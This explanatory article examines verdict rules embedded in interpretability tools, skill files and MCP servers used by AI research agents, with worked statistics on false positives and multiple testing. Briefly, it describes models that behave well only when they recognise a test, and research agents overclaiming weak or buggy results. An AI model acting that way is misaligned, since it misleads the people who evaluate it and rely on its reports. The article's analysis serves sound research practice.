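# Verdict rules built into the research tools that AI agents use

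## Research agents and the tools they call

A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, calls software tools, reads the results and writes conclusions with little human input. AI companies and university groups use these agents to study other AI models, and the agents work largely through tools that someone else wrote. Some tools return only a measurement, while others also return an interpretation, such as the label "causal" or a sentence on how to word the finding. A verdict rule is a rule that turns a measurement into such a claim. An agent can apply one across many experiments even if no researcher on the project chose it.

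A language model on its own only produces text. To run an experiment, it writes a request that names a tool and gives the inputs. A surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This exchange is a tool call. Before the first tool call, the model reads the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in which the researcher normally describes the task.

### Five ways to look for a direction

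Much of this work belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer. At each layer, a language model represents every word or word-piece as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and often find that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether some direction in a model represents the concept "this is a test". This matters to safety testers because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass the test and may misbehave afterwards.

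A linear probe is a simple classifier of activations. The researcher collects activations *a* from prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use, then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·a + b* is high for the tests and low for the rest. If the probe also sorts new prompts correctly, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, though the model may not use it.

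A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and a feature that switches on for exam-like prompts might represent "this is a test". Many features, but not all, have a meaning that a person can name, as Barez notes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*.

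Activation patching uses two runs of the model, for example on the same request with and without signs of a test. The researcher copies the activations at one place in the first run into the second, and measures how far the second run's output moves towards the first's. A large move means this place carries something the output depends on.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, so *a* becomes *a + αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* is the strength. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) gives a harmless example. Given the prompt "Hello, my name is", the unsteered model wrote about someone named Michael at the University of Iowa. With a feature for Spanish turned up, it wrote about someone named Carlos on his way to the University of Costa Rica.

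The logit lens feeds activations from a middle layer straight into the model's last step, which scores every possible next word. The output is a ranked list of the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Researchers can put a direction through the same step, and a list headed by "exam" and "evaluation" would suggest what the direction represents.

Only patching and steering change anything inside the model, so claims that a direction is causal usually rest on one of them. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, said in *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that steering is good causal proof that a mechanism matters but a poor way to repair a model. He also said that in an earlier Goodfire demo, too little steering did nothing and too much produced gibberish. Whether a direction "has an effect"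 therefore depends partly on the chosen steering strength.

### One cycle of an experiment

An agent might run the example as follows (the numbers are invented). In the system prompt, the researcher asks whether the model has a "this is a test" direction. The agent hypothesises that the direction is the average difference between activations on test-like and ordinary prompts at layer 20. It calls a probe tool, which returns an accuracy of 93%. This result is encouraging but correlational, so the agent next calls a steering tool, and the share of risky requests that the model refuses rises from 40% to 58%. A careful agent repeats the call with a random direction of the same length, and the model now refuses 46%. The agent can try another layer, ask for more prompts or stop. It stops and writes in its report that the direction is causal.

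That word is a judgment about the returned numbers. Someone or something had to decide that the difference between 58% and 46% was large enough, that one random direction was an adequate control, and that refusals were the right thing to count.

*You and Your Research Agent*, an October 2025 post by Goodfire, describes runs of the company's experimenter agent, Scribe. Goodfire distinguishes developer agents, which build or fix software, from experimenter agents, which produce a finished experiment with a conclusion. Scribe works in a notebook, a document that mixes code, results and notes. It sends code by tool call and gets back text, images and errors. In one early trial, Goodfire gave Scribe a genomics model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. It found a feature that responds to ribosomal RNA, which human researchers had already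 described in a publication. In another trial, Scribe computed the difference between an image model's activations for smiling and frowning faces, then used that difference to steer new images.

The agents were worse at judging results. A developer agent can run a test suite to see whether its code passes, but an experimenter agent has no comparable check, and Goodfire found its agents "biased toward optimism". The agents described an F1 score of 0.5 (a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) as "meaningful signal", and they accepted a perfect 100% that came from a bug. Goodfire doesn't report how often this happened, and the models of 2025 are now old. Still, these mistakes suggest why a toolmaker might want to put verdict rules into a tool, so that an agent with poor judgement could rely on the better judgement of whoever wrote the rules.

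Scribe's notebook tool mostly returns the output of code that the agent wrote, with little text added by the tool's makers. The makers of more specialised tools have much more room to add their own wording.

### Where a toolmaker's words reach the agent

Many of these tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to outside software. An MCP server, such as openinterp-mcp for interpretability, provides the tools. A client in the program that runs the agent sends requests to the server and passes back the results.

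An agent sees a tool's description before it uses the tool. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification for tool calls, every tool has a name, a description of what it does, and a formal list of its inputs. The description also affects how the agent behaves. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives an example from the launch of Claude's web search. Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results, and Anthropic corrected this by rewriting the tool's description. The description of a steering tool could likewise include a rule that effects above some size count as causal, and the agent would see that rule before it ran anything.

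Server instructions cover a whole set of tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) defines them as optional guidance for language models on how to use the server effectively. They typically contain an order of steps or a shared limit on requests. A client may skip the request that fetches them, and modelcontextprotocol.info's *Server Instructions in Practice* notes that the agent then never sees the text.

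The Model Context Protocol blog (2025) reports a small test of how models respond to the instructions. GPT-5-Mini followed a recommended three-step procedure for reviewing code in 8 of 10 sessions with the instructions and 2 of 10 without. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 9 of 10 with them and 10 of 10 without. The test measured the order of tool calls, which is quite different from a scientific conclusion.

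A skill file contains instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the file's description. Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and later released it as an open standard. At startup the agent reads only each skill's name and short description. If a skill seems to fit the task, the agent reads the full text and may then open other files or run scripts from the same folder. According to the standard's website, Agent Skills, a skill can be written once and used in any compatible agent. A skill for steering experiments might explain how to choose *α*. It might also contain a reporting instruction, such as to write "no causal role" whenever the effect falls below 10 points.

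The text a tool returns is the last thing the agent reads from it before drawing a conclusion. Model Context Protocol lets a server return plain text and structured data, and the structured part can be a number, a string, a true-or-false value or a larger object. Both "0.18" and "0.18, causal" are therefore valid results. Error messages can also carry rules. The specification recommends that clients pass errors from a tool's execution on to the model so that it can correct itself, and Anthropic advises toolmakers to make these messages specific and usable. If a steering tool were called without a control direction, it could return an error instead of running and explain why the control is needed. That would be a rule of method, and quite possibly a good one.

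The system prompt, where researchers are supposed to set such standards, can also contain text they didn't write. Anthropic has the agent load the name and description of every installed skill into it. The program that hosts the agent may also add server instructions, which GitHub (2025) describes as acting "like a system prompt". The Model Context Protocol blog advises makers of client software to show users the text that servers add and to let them switch it off. A researcher whose software does neither may not know what text the agent has received.

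Seer, a small library for interpretability agents, has the researcher define the environment, tools and prompts as code, so the researcher can write all of their text, or at least read it all before the run.

### From labelling pipelines to agents that choose experiments

Early automated interpretability gave language models few choices. In 2023 a team at OpenAI used a fixed procedure in which GPT-4 was shown text that activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and asked to describe the neuron. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando object that such one-shot labels rest on little evidence and often fail when someone looks for counterexamples. In 2024 MAIA, an agent for studying vision models, designed its own tests by generating and editing images. In a research agenda that has not yet produced a finished system, Barez proposes an agent that would also choose among methods such as steering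 and activation patching, and then correct the model it had studied.

InterpAgent, built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, uses agents to interpret SAE features in language models. A supervising agent directs two others. FeatureFinder takes groups of prompts, such as prompts in Spanish and prompts in other languages, and searches for features that are more active on one group. FeatureExplainer takes a feature and proposes a hypothesis about what activates it. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the hypothesis where it failed. InterpAgent ranks the competing hypotheses on seven metrics. Steering is available as an extra test but doesn't count toward the ranking by default, so a top-ranked explanation may have no causal evidence behind it.

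The loop clearly helped in one case, where the one-shot label for a feature referred to knowledge and troubleshooting in technology and missed that the feature responds to informal French. Overall, a revised hypothesis ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the loop, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently beats the one-shot label, but the comparison is harder to interpret because up to four revisions competed against a single original. If all five were equally good and the ranking were random, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The results look like a clear success against a 50% baseline, but are roughly what chance would give if the baseline is 80%.

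By default, InterpAgent's instructions have FeatureExplainer stop revising a hypothesis when it reaches 80% accuracy on the test prompts and 85% confidence. The confidence is a rating from a language model acting as critic. The instructions give "Feature 4351 detects German modal verbs with 87% confidence" as an example of the final report, and a reader could easily take that 87% for a measured probability. In the paper's trial on single neurons, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando count 12 of 14 explanations as better than chance, a threshold of 50%. They list the accuracy for six of the neurons, and only four of those would meet the 80% threshold.

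Marin-Llobet and Ferrando chose these numbers for their own study and printed the prompts in full, so anyone can check them. People who download InterpAgent get the same numbers as defaults, in a system prompt they did not write. Goodfire's Silico is a similar product on a larger scale, a commercial research agent that grew out of the company's internal tools and costs $1,000 a month. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that users praise Silico's "research taste", which he attributed to Goodfire's researchers having written every skill, prompt and tool by hand. Customers are paying, in part, for those researchers' judgement about which experiments to run and how to interpret the results.

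The judgement built into a research tool may well be better than its users' own. The standard behind a finding can come from the researcher, from a toolmaker who never saw the experiment, or from the agent as it worked. When an agent reports "this direction is causal", readers can't tell from that sentence who decided what counts as causal.

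## What a verdict rule is, with examples from current tools

An experiment records a measurement *m*, and a statistic *s(m)* reduces it to one number. Comparing that number with a cutoff *c*, the value at which the conclusion changes, gives a label *V(s, c)*, which is the conclusion. The report then expresses that label in a sentence such as "this direction is causal".

In the invented steering experiment above, the measurement was a record of which risky requests the model refused. One sensible statistic is the gap of 12 points between the candidate direction and the random one. A simple verdict rule would then be:

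*V(s, c)* = "causal" if *s ≥ c*, and "not supported" if *s < c*

If steering along a direction raises refusals by 12 points more than one random direction does, a cutoff of 10 points gives the verdict "causal" and a cutoff of 15 gives "not supported" for the same model. The wording can also change the message. "Causal" might be reported as "this direction makes the model refuse" or as "steering raised refusals by 12 points more than one random direction did".

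A rule can have several cutoffs. OpenInterp's *FabricationGuard* is a probe that scores a prompt from 0 to 1 for the risk that the language model Qwen3.6-27B will make something up. A score below 0.4 means low risk, a score from 0.4 to 0.684 means moderate risk, and anything higher gets a flag. In "abstain" mode, the software also replaces the answer to a high-scoring prompt with an expression of uncertainty.

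An embedded rule fixes at least one of the cutoff, the label and the wording before the researcher's study begins. For example, a tool could return "causal" or "not supported" but require the researcher to supply the cutoff. The choice of statistic matters too, but this definition leaves it out because every tool needs one to return anything, so including it would make the definition cover every tool. NeuronScope, an interpretability server for agents, has a command that switches off one component of a model and returns the change in the model's predictions, and the agent has to decide whether that change is large.

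### Defaults, scores, criteria and caveats

Four other things look like embedded rules, and in practice they shade into them.

A default parameter changes a measurement without determining what the result means. If a steering tool uses a strength of 5 unless the agent picks another value, that default affects only the size of the effect. The circuit search in mlxterp, an open-source interpretability library, is harder to classify. It looks for the smallest set of model components that produces a behaviour, and the example in COAI Research's *Agentic Interpretability Guide* gives it a threshold of 0.01. The threshold is a search setting, but it also works as a cutoff because it helps determine which components are included in "the circuit". The researcher can at least see it in the code and change it.

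A benchmark score describes how well a system did on a fixed test. It becomes a verdict when someone attaches a pass mark. Orchestra Research's *Saelens*, a skill file for training SAEs, lists explained variance, a common quality score, with a target of more than 90%. The file has no instructions for interpreting a score of 88%, but an agent could easily report that the SAE failed.

Researchers who pre-register a criterion commit to a cutoff for their own study before they see the data. A tool could apply the same cutoff, but the tool's developer would have chosen it, and not for that particular study. The cutoffs in SIEVE, a program for auditing linear probes, are the developer's own criteria when the developer audits a probe, but embedded rules when anyone else downloads the program. *Probing is not enough: a validity audit for any probe* (2026), by SIEVE's developer, lists them. The probe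 must beat chance by at least 0.03 and simple text statistics by at least 0.02, and steering must beat every control, with an effect that grows with steering strength (a correlation of at least 0.5).

The developer tried SIEVE on a direction that earlier research had shown to control refusals. Adding the direction raised the refusal rate to 98% and beat every control by 34 to 50 points. Subtracting it changed the rate by only 18 points, while an unrelated direction changed it by 17. SIEVE withheld its strongest label, "causally_sufficient", because a direction must beat the controls both when added and when subtracted. The developer admits that this rule may be badly calibrated for directions that work mainly when added. Someone writing a criterion for this one experiment might reasonably have tested only addition.

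A bare caveat, such as "tested on one layer of one model", leaves the conclusion to the reader. SIEVE's audit card includes such caveats, but it also lists which claims the evidence allows and which it doesn't. That list is a reporting instruction, even though it is meant to make people more careful.

### A causality verdict from openinterp-mcp

The server openinterp-mcp has a built-in rule for the question in the steering example. It is a small beta project by Caio Vicentino, who introduced it as the first interpretability server for the Model Context Protocol. The launch page for OpenInterpretability, the wider project, showed three followers. Few people may be using the server, but it is a clear example of the design.

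The researcher runs a model on their own or rented hardware, and an agent controls the experiments through eight tools. Most of the tools check the connection or return measurements, such as a probe's accuracy or the model's text with and without steering. For the last tool, the agent only has to name a direction. According to OpenInterp, the tool then runs "three mandatory checks" on that direction and returns one of five labels: causal, weak-causal, epiphenomenal-softmax, epiphenomenal-template or undetermined.

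A direction is worth testing by steering even when a probe already works well. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared several ways of finding a direction for tool use in Llama-3.1-70B. The direction that best separated the two kinds of activations did not change the model's behaviour the most. A simple difference between averages suppressed tool use far more strongly than the probe's direction did.

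**The random-feature baseline** compares the candidate with random features, because any large enough push can disturb a model. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in strategic games, strong steering along a chosen direction flipped the model's decision in 78–99% of cases, while a random direction of the same length flipped 10–30%. Without this control, researchers would credit the chosen direction with some changes that almost any push would have caused.

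Vicentino's own paper, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, gives a reason not to stop at this check. It looked for SAE features that could make a model better at recognising what it doesn't know. Switching off 200 selected features had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than switching off 200 random ones. But when Claude graded the answers, wrong answers about people and things the model should have known had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct answers had fallen from 8% to zero. Switching off the selected features had made the model invent more, and Vicentino concludes that beating random features is necessary but not sufficient.

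**Control-token normalisation** appears in the project's README, the description that comes with the software, without a formula. The name suggests that the tool compares the change in the words of interest with the change in unrelated control words. A model gives each possible next word a score *z*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)*

Probabilities must sum to one, so a word can become more likely simply because its competitors became less likely. Suppose the model is choosing between "Sorry", with a score of 1, and "Sure", with a score of 2, which gives "Sorry" a probability of about 27%. If steering lowers the score of "Sure" to 1, the probability of "Sorry" rises to 50%, even though its own score hasn't changed. Measuring other words too can show whether the steering had an effect specific to the word of interest.

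**The structural-rigidity sweep** repeats the steering at different strengths. An effect that grows steadily with strength is more convincing than one that appears at a single setting. The README doesn't explain "structural rigidity", which may also mean that the tool checks for outputs that keep the same form at every strength.

Very strong steering can mislead in either direction. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* warns that it can act as an "answer-token button", making the model choose the letter A, for example, whatever A stands for. Careful experimenters often swap the meanings of A and B in half the trials. The pushes towards A then cancel out in the average, so a very large effect looks like no effect. A sweep therefore needs to include moderate strengths, but the README doesn't give the range the tool uses.

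The README doesn't define the five labels either. "Causal" and "weak-causal" presumably go to directions that do well on the checks. An epiphenomenon is a by-product, so the two "epiphenomenal" labels should mean that the direction accompanies the behaviour without producing it. "Softmax" seems to refer to an apparent effect that comes from shifting probabilities, as in the "Sorry" example, and "template" to one that depends on a fixed format in the prompt or the answer. "Undetermined" presumably means that the checks were inconclusive. An agent that receives only the label has to make similar guesses to explain the result.

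Neither OpenInterp's current README nor an older one gives the cutoffs between the labels, but the software is open source, so a researcher can look for them in the code. The READMEs also don't specify whether the tool returns the raw results with the verdict. An agent that needs numbers can call the separate steering tool, which returns a normalised effect. But the agent could not tell from the README how close a "weak-causal" direction was to being "causal".

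Two other functions are for use after the verdict. One publishes a result in the Atlas, the project's public collection, with a permanent identifier like those journals give to papers. The other has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, re-run and verify a published claim. The older README lists both among the agent's tools, so an agent could in principle have tested a direction, published the finding and ordered its replication, all by tool call. In the current version they are ordinary Python functions outside the server. OpenInterp says it made the change because they take minutes to run. An agent that can write and run Python could still use them. If the replicating agent applies the same checks with the same cutoffs, its agreement confirms that the result is repeatable but doesn't show that the cutoffs are sensible.

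### Targets and recipes in two skill files

Orchestra Research publishes skill files for AI research, including one for SAELens and one for TransformerLens, two popular interpretability libraries. Other collections carry copies of them. The SAELens file covers loading, training and using SAEs, and it gives four targets for a trained SAE:

| Metric | Target | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50–200 | Average number of active features per token (a word or word-piece) |
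| CE loss score | 80–95% | How much of the model's predictive performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations |
| Dead features | Under 5% | Share of features that never activate |
| Explained variance | Over 90% | How closely the reconstruction matches the activations |

Orchestra Research briefly explains what each metric means but gives no reason or source for the targets. The file cites Anthropic's finding that human evaluators judged 70% of SAE features interpretable, which is a different measure. The file's current version, 1.0.1, has new code for a newer release of the library but the same four targets as version 1.0.0.

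Someone who trains SAEs would probably read these numbers as typical values, but an agent could take them more literally. A CE loss score of 97% lies outside the target range, although a higher score means the SAE preserves more of the model's performance. The L0 target is a fixed number of features, whatever the size of the model or the dictionary. An SAE that reconstructs activations well with only 40 features per token would fall below that target, and the agent might retrain a good SAE to make it less sparse.

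The file's advice on results is just as brief. If the features are not interpretable, the agent should increase the sparsity penalty, which makes the SAE use fewer features at a time, or switch to an SAE with a fixed number of active features. In version 1.0.0 of the file, Orchestra Research's *SAELens*, a code comment describes a higher penalty as "sparser, more interpretable". The new version drops the comment but keeps the advice. Both versions note elsewhere that a higher penalty makes the SAE less accurate. Neither mentions that the features may be hard to interpret because the model has no neat concept there to find.

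The TransformerLens file has no numerical targets. Its recipe for activation patching uses two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and measures how far each patch moves the model from "Rome" towards "Paris". The checklist ends with "Identify causal hotspots" but doesn't specify how large an effect counts as a hotspot. The file therefore supplies the label for the result, but the agent has to choose the cutoff.

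Another recipe, in Orchestra Research's *TransformerLens*, searches for induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. When A appears again after the sequence A B, an induction head attends from the later A back to B, which helps the model predict B again. The agent feeds GPT-2 small the three tokens A B A and measures how strongly each head attends from the last A to B. A comment in the code then reads, "Heads with high scores are induction heads", and the next line selects the five heads with the highest scores.

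This rule always returns five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, even if all the scores are low. A worse problem is that it can't distinguish induction heads from heads that always look at the previous token. In the sequence A B A, B is both the token that followed the first A and the token immediately before the last A, so both kinds of head would score highly. With a longer repeated sequence, the two positions would be different and the test could tell these heads apart. An agent that knows the field might notice this and change the test, but one that follows the recipe as written could report the wrong components with no sign of an error. The induction recipe also has no step for checking the result by ablation (removing components and seeing what changes), which Orchestra Research recommends for a different workflow in the same file.

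### Ready-made conclusions in mlxterp

*Democratizing Mechanistic Interpretability* (Schacht, 2026) introduced mlxterp, a library for interpretability research on Apple computers. An agent can import it directly into its Python code, so no server is needed.

The library's workflows chain several analyses together. To find out which parts of a model produce a behaviour, an agent supplies two contrasting prompts and calls one function. The library estimates what each component contributes to the output, then patches the feed-forward layers, the attention layers and finally the individual attention heads. It returns the result of each step with a summary and a "narrative", and a report generator can turn everything into a formatted document. COAI Research describes the summary as a "Quick overview" for people and "Decision input" for agents. An agent can produce a finished report without opening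 the results of each step.

The library also has a mode for experiments that run overnight. A person writes the research question and a setup file with the model and metrics, which the agent must not change. The agent then designs experiments, logs the results and keeps the "informative" ones. Each log entry has a written conclusion and a flag for whether the experiment was informative. In one of the guide's examples, the calling code writes both fields. In another, it passes a measurement and a hypothesis to the library's experiment runner and reads both fields from the result, so the library appears to have filled them in. The guide doesn't give the rule for "informative". If the rule favours large effects, the person who reads the findings in the morning will see those and may never look at the rest.

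One sample entry draws a conclusion that is broader than its evidence. The hypothesis is that a component in layer 5 "handles factual recall". The recorded effects are 0.82 for layer 5 and 0.15 for layer 10, and the conclusion begins with "Confirmed". An effect of 0.82 is good evidence that layer 5 matters for the prompts in the experiment, but the claim that it handles factual recall in general is much broader. The entry is an illustration in a manual, but an agent may well use it as a model for its own entries.

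The library can also have a language model name SAE features, and then test whether a feature responds consistently to related texts. The test returns PASS or FAIL, plus details. Again, the guide doesn't give the pass mark.

### Explicit rules in medicine and insurance

Outside interpretability, two systems have much more explicit rules. Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold (2026), in *VERITAS*, describe a team of agents that tests medical hypotheses on heart and brain scans. The agents plan the analysis, measure organs or tumours, run statistical code and answer YES, NO or INCONCLUSIVE. A separate rule converts the same statistics into a label:

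- SUPPORTED: *p* is below 0.05 and the effect has the claimed direction.
- REFUTED: *p* is below 0.05 and the effect has the opposite direction, or *p* is at least 0.05 and the study's power is at least 0.80.
- UNDERPOWERED: *p* is at least 0.05 and the power is below 0.80.
- INVALID: the data cannot test the hypothesis, or the analysis fails.

Here *p* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Power is the probability that the study would detect an effect of a given size if that effect existed. The distinction between REFUTED and UNDERPOWERED is useful in cases like one comparison of brain tumours, which had only 13 patients in one group and a power of 0.38. Its failure to find a difference was very weak evidence that there was none.

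The rule applies judgements consistently, but someone still has to decide the smallest effect worth detecting. Stoffl and colleagues argue that the rule removes subjective judgement because its only free parameters are that effect size and the significance level, but the power cutoff of 0.80 is also a free parameter. Their own example shows how the choice of effect size can matter. They compared heart function in 30 patients with an enlarged, weakened heart and 30 healthy people. The power was 0.48 for detecting a difference of half a standard deviation and 0.86 for 0.8 standard deviations. The real difference was so large that the choice didn't affect the verdict, but if *p* had been 0.2, the same data would have been UNDERPOWERED by the first standard and REFUTED by the second.

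Stoffl and colleagues show the agents in VERITAS the statistics but withhold the label, so that they can compare it with the agents' own answer. If the agents had the label, they could simply copy it, and the comparison would not test their judgement. The label therefore works more like a benchmark score for the agents, although it still works like a verdict for the reader. With GPT-5.2 and a smaller companion model, the rate of overclaims, meaning YES answers where the evidence did not earn the label SUPPORTED, was 20.0%.

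By contrast, the free version of the insurance tool mcp-chainladder returns test statistics and *p*-values without interpreting them. The tests check whether the data fit the assumptions of the chain ladder, a method that estimates how much an insurer still has to pay on past years' claims by assuming that recent claims will grow as older ones did. The paid version, datalattice's *interpret_diagnostics*, adds an interpretation at every step.

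The tool gives each test a verdict of "strong evidence", "significant", "borderline" or "no evidence". It adds a recommended action, such as giving weight only to recent years, and a summary "written so Claude can read it back to the user without further interpretation". It then combines the results into a one-sentence overall verdict. Its description recommends it for questions such as "should I publish this?" The tool therefore sets the cutoffs, labels and wording together, and customers pay for that interpretation.

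The description refers to "the standard p-value cutoffs" without listing them, so a *p*-value of 0.06 could be "borderline" or "no evidence", depending on the cutoffs the developer chose. "No evidence" is also easy to misread. It means the test found no evidence of a broken assumption, which could be because the assumption holds or because there are too few data to tell. VERITAS has a separate label for too little data, which this set of four verdicts lacks.

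Still, datalattice returns the statistic and *p*-value with each verdict, so an agent can check the verdict or ignore it. The free and paid versions run the same tests on the same data, so a researcher could give some agents one version and the rest the other, and directly measure how much the built-in interpretation changes the agents' reports.

The table compares the cases. Where a tool's documents don't answer a question, the entry is "not stated".

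| Case | What is measured | Who set the cutoff | Does the agent see the raw numbers? | Is the wording dictated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openinterp-mcp, causality check | Effects of steering, compared with controls and across strengths | The developer; values not stated in the README | Not stated; a separate tool returns steering effects | The label is fixed, the rest is open |
| SAELens skill file | Four quality metrics for a trained SAE | Orchestra Research | Yes | No |
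| TransformerLens skill file | Effects of patching; attention scores | Orchestra Research for induction heads, the agent for "hotspots" | Yes | Partly: high-scoring heads "are induction heads" |
| mlxterp | Effects of patching; responses of SAE features | The caller for circuits; not stated for "informative" and PASS | Yes | A narrative and report come ready-made, but the agent can write its own |
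| VERITAS | *p*-value, direction of effect and power | Stoffl and colleagues | Yes, but not the label | The agents must choose YES, NO or INCONCLUSIVE |
| mcp-chainladder, paid version | Fit of insurance data to the method's assumptions | datalattice; the caller can change the cutoff for outliers | Yes | Yes, in a summary for Claude to read back |

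## What a tool's verdict can and cannot establish

Suppose a tool labels the candidate "this is a test" direction "causal", and the agent writes in its report that the model refuses more requests because it recognises a test. The label supports that sentence only if four other things are true:

- The measurement tracks the property in the claim. Steering might raise refusals by making the model more cautious about everything, and then the higher refusal rate would have nothing to do with tests.
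- Someone calibrated the cutoff on cases with known answers. A cutoff of 10 points is informative if most directions above it proved to be causal and most directions below it did not.
- The new case resembles the old ones. A cutoff that worked for one small chat model may be far too low for a model that almost any push disturbs.
- The verdict allows for the number of attempts. If an agent tries 40 directions and reports the best, that direction will probably look good even if none of the 40 does anything.

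Some of these premises are already doubtful in current tools, as SIEVE's steering rule and the fixed L0 target in the SAELens skill file showed. If a premise is false, the label is a poor reason to believe the direction is causal, although it may be causal anyway.

### How often a "causal" label is right

A rule can have respectable error rates and still be wrong most of the times it returns "causal". Suppose an agent tests 200 directions, of which 10 are causal. The rule labels 80% of the causal directions "causal" (its sensitivity) and gives the same label to 10% of the others (its false-positive rate). The agent then gets 8 correct "causal" labels and 19 incorrect ones, so only about 30% of its "causal" labels are right.

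If *π* is the share of candidates that are causal, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

share of "causal" labels that are right = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

A stricter rule with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1% would give 6 correct labels and about 2 incorrect ones, so about 76% would be right. But it would miss four causal directions, while the looser rule misses two. The better rule depends on how the agent will use the labels. An agent looking for leads to test in a cheap follow-up experiment can tolerate 19 incorrect labels, but an agent about to publish can't. A toolmaker who fixes the cutoff in advance applies the same rule to both agents.

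The share *π* matters as much as the rule. If half of the 200 directions were causal, the looser rule would return 80 correct labels and 10 incorrect ones, so 89% would be right. A developer could easily get a result like this by testing a tool on directions that earlier research had picked out as promising. If an agent then ran the same tool on every feature in an SAE's dictionary, where few candidates are causal, the label would be far less trustworthy, even if the error rates were exactly as the developer measured them.

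A rule can have this problem even when its overall accuracy is high. In the original example, the looser rule labels 179 of the 200 directions correctly (89.5%). A rule that never returned "causal" would label 190 correctly (95%) but would find no causal directions. Calculating these figures for a real tool requires its error rates, which come from known-answer tests, and at least a rough estimate of *π*.

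### Many attempts and combined tests

Many verdict rules rely on a *p*-value below 0.05, which a well-calibrated test produces 5% of the time when there is no real effect. If an agent runs such a test at 20 layers, the results are independent, and no layer has a real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests would need a *p*-value below 0.0025.

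Correcting for multiple comparisons requires a count of the tests that were run. A tool that examines one direction per call can't make the correction unless it also stores the earlier calls. The agent's transcript usually contains them, but the count should include every change of prompts, steering strength or outcome measure that the agent made while looking for an effect. If the agent reports only its last call, readers see an uncorrected *p*-value and can't tell that earlier tests were left out.

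Rules that combine several tests differ enormously in how easy they are to pass. With no real effect and independent tests, a rule that requires "either of two" tests to succeed passes with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A rule that requires "at least 4 of 6" passes with probability

Σ C(6, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁶⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 4, 5 and 6

where C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tests out of six. This comes to about 0.009%, more than a thousand times less. Both rules could return the same word, "supported".

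| Rule | No effect, independent tests | No effect, tests always agree | Real effect that each test detects half the time, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 9.75% | 5% | 75% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 5% | 25% |
| At least 4 of 6 | 0.009% | 5% | 34% |

The 0.009% figure assumes that the six tests are independent. If they always agreed, "at least 4 of 6" would pass by accident 5% of the time, nearly 600 times as often. Even occasional agreement raises the rate considerably. If the tests were independent in nine experiments out of ten, but a shared fault made them all give the same answer in the tenth, the rule would pass by accident about 0.5% of the time, roughly 60 times as often as under full independence. Agreement has the opposite effect on "either of two", making it harder to pass by accident because the second test no longer adds another chance to pass.

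Interpretability tests are likely to be dependent on each other. Testing six steering strengths on the same 50 prompts, with the same model grading the refusals, is closer to running one experiment than six. If the prompts contain a word that the steering direction promotes, all six results will be misleading.

### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

This arithmetic doesn't help if the tool makes the wrong kind of measurement. For example, a probe's accuracy can't show that the model uses the information the probe found.

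*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. The bottom rung covers associations, such as a correlation between certain activations and refusals. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, such as steering. The top rung covers counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the rung above.

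For example, if a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model refuses, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might represent some other concept, such as violent language, that affects both the activations and the refusals. The probe would be just as accurate in either case, so more probe data of the same kind couldn't show which explanation is correct.

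Steering avoids this objection, but it supports only the narrow claim that changing the activations here changes refusals under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the direction *the* refusal mechanism, and that the effect may not extend to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). So even if openinterp-mcp's "causal" label came from flawless steering tests, an agent should not restate it as "this direction controls refusal".

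*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested a common step from association to intervention in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, many layers contain dozens of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Developers sometimes shrink the models by removing experts. They often choose which ones to remove using statistics from ordinary runs, assuming that an expert the router uses more is more important.

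The audit covered four such statistics: how often the router picks an expert, the average weight it gives that expert when it does, the size of the expert's activations, and how much those activations vary. With five layers in each of three models, this made 60 combinations. For each combination, Engmann and colleagues took 200 positions in a text and ranked the active experts at each position by the statistic. They then compared how much the prediction of the next token worsened when they switched off only the highest-ranked expert and when they switched off only the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic tracked importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should usually worsen the prediction more.

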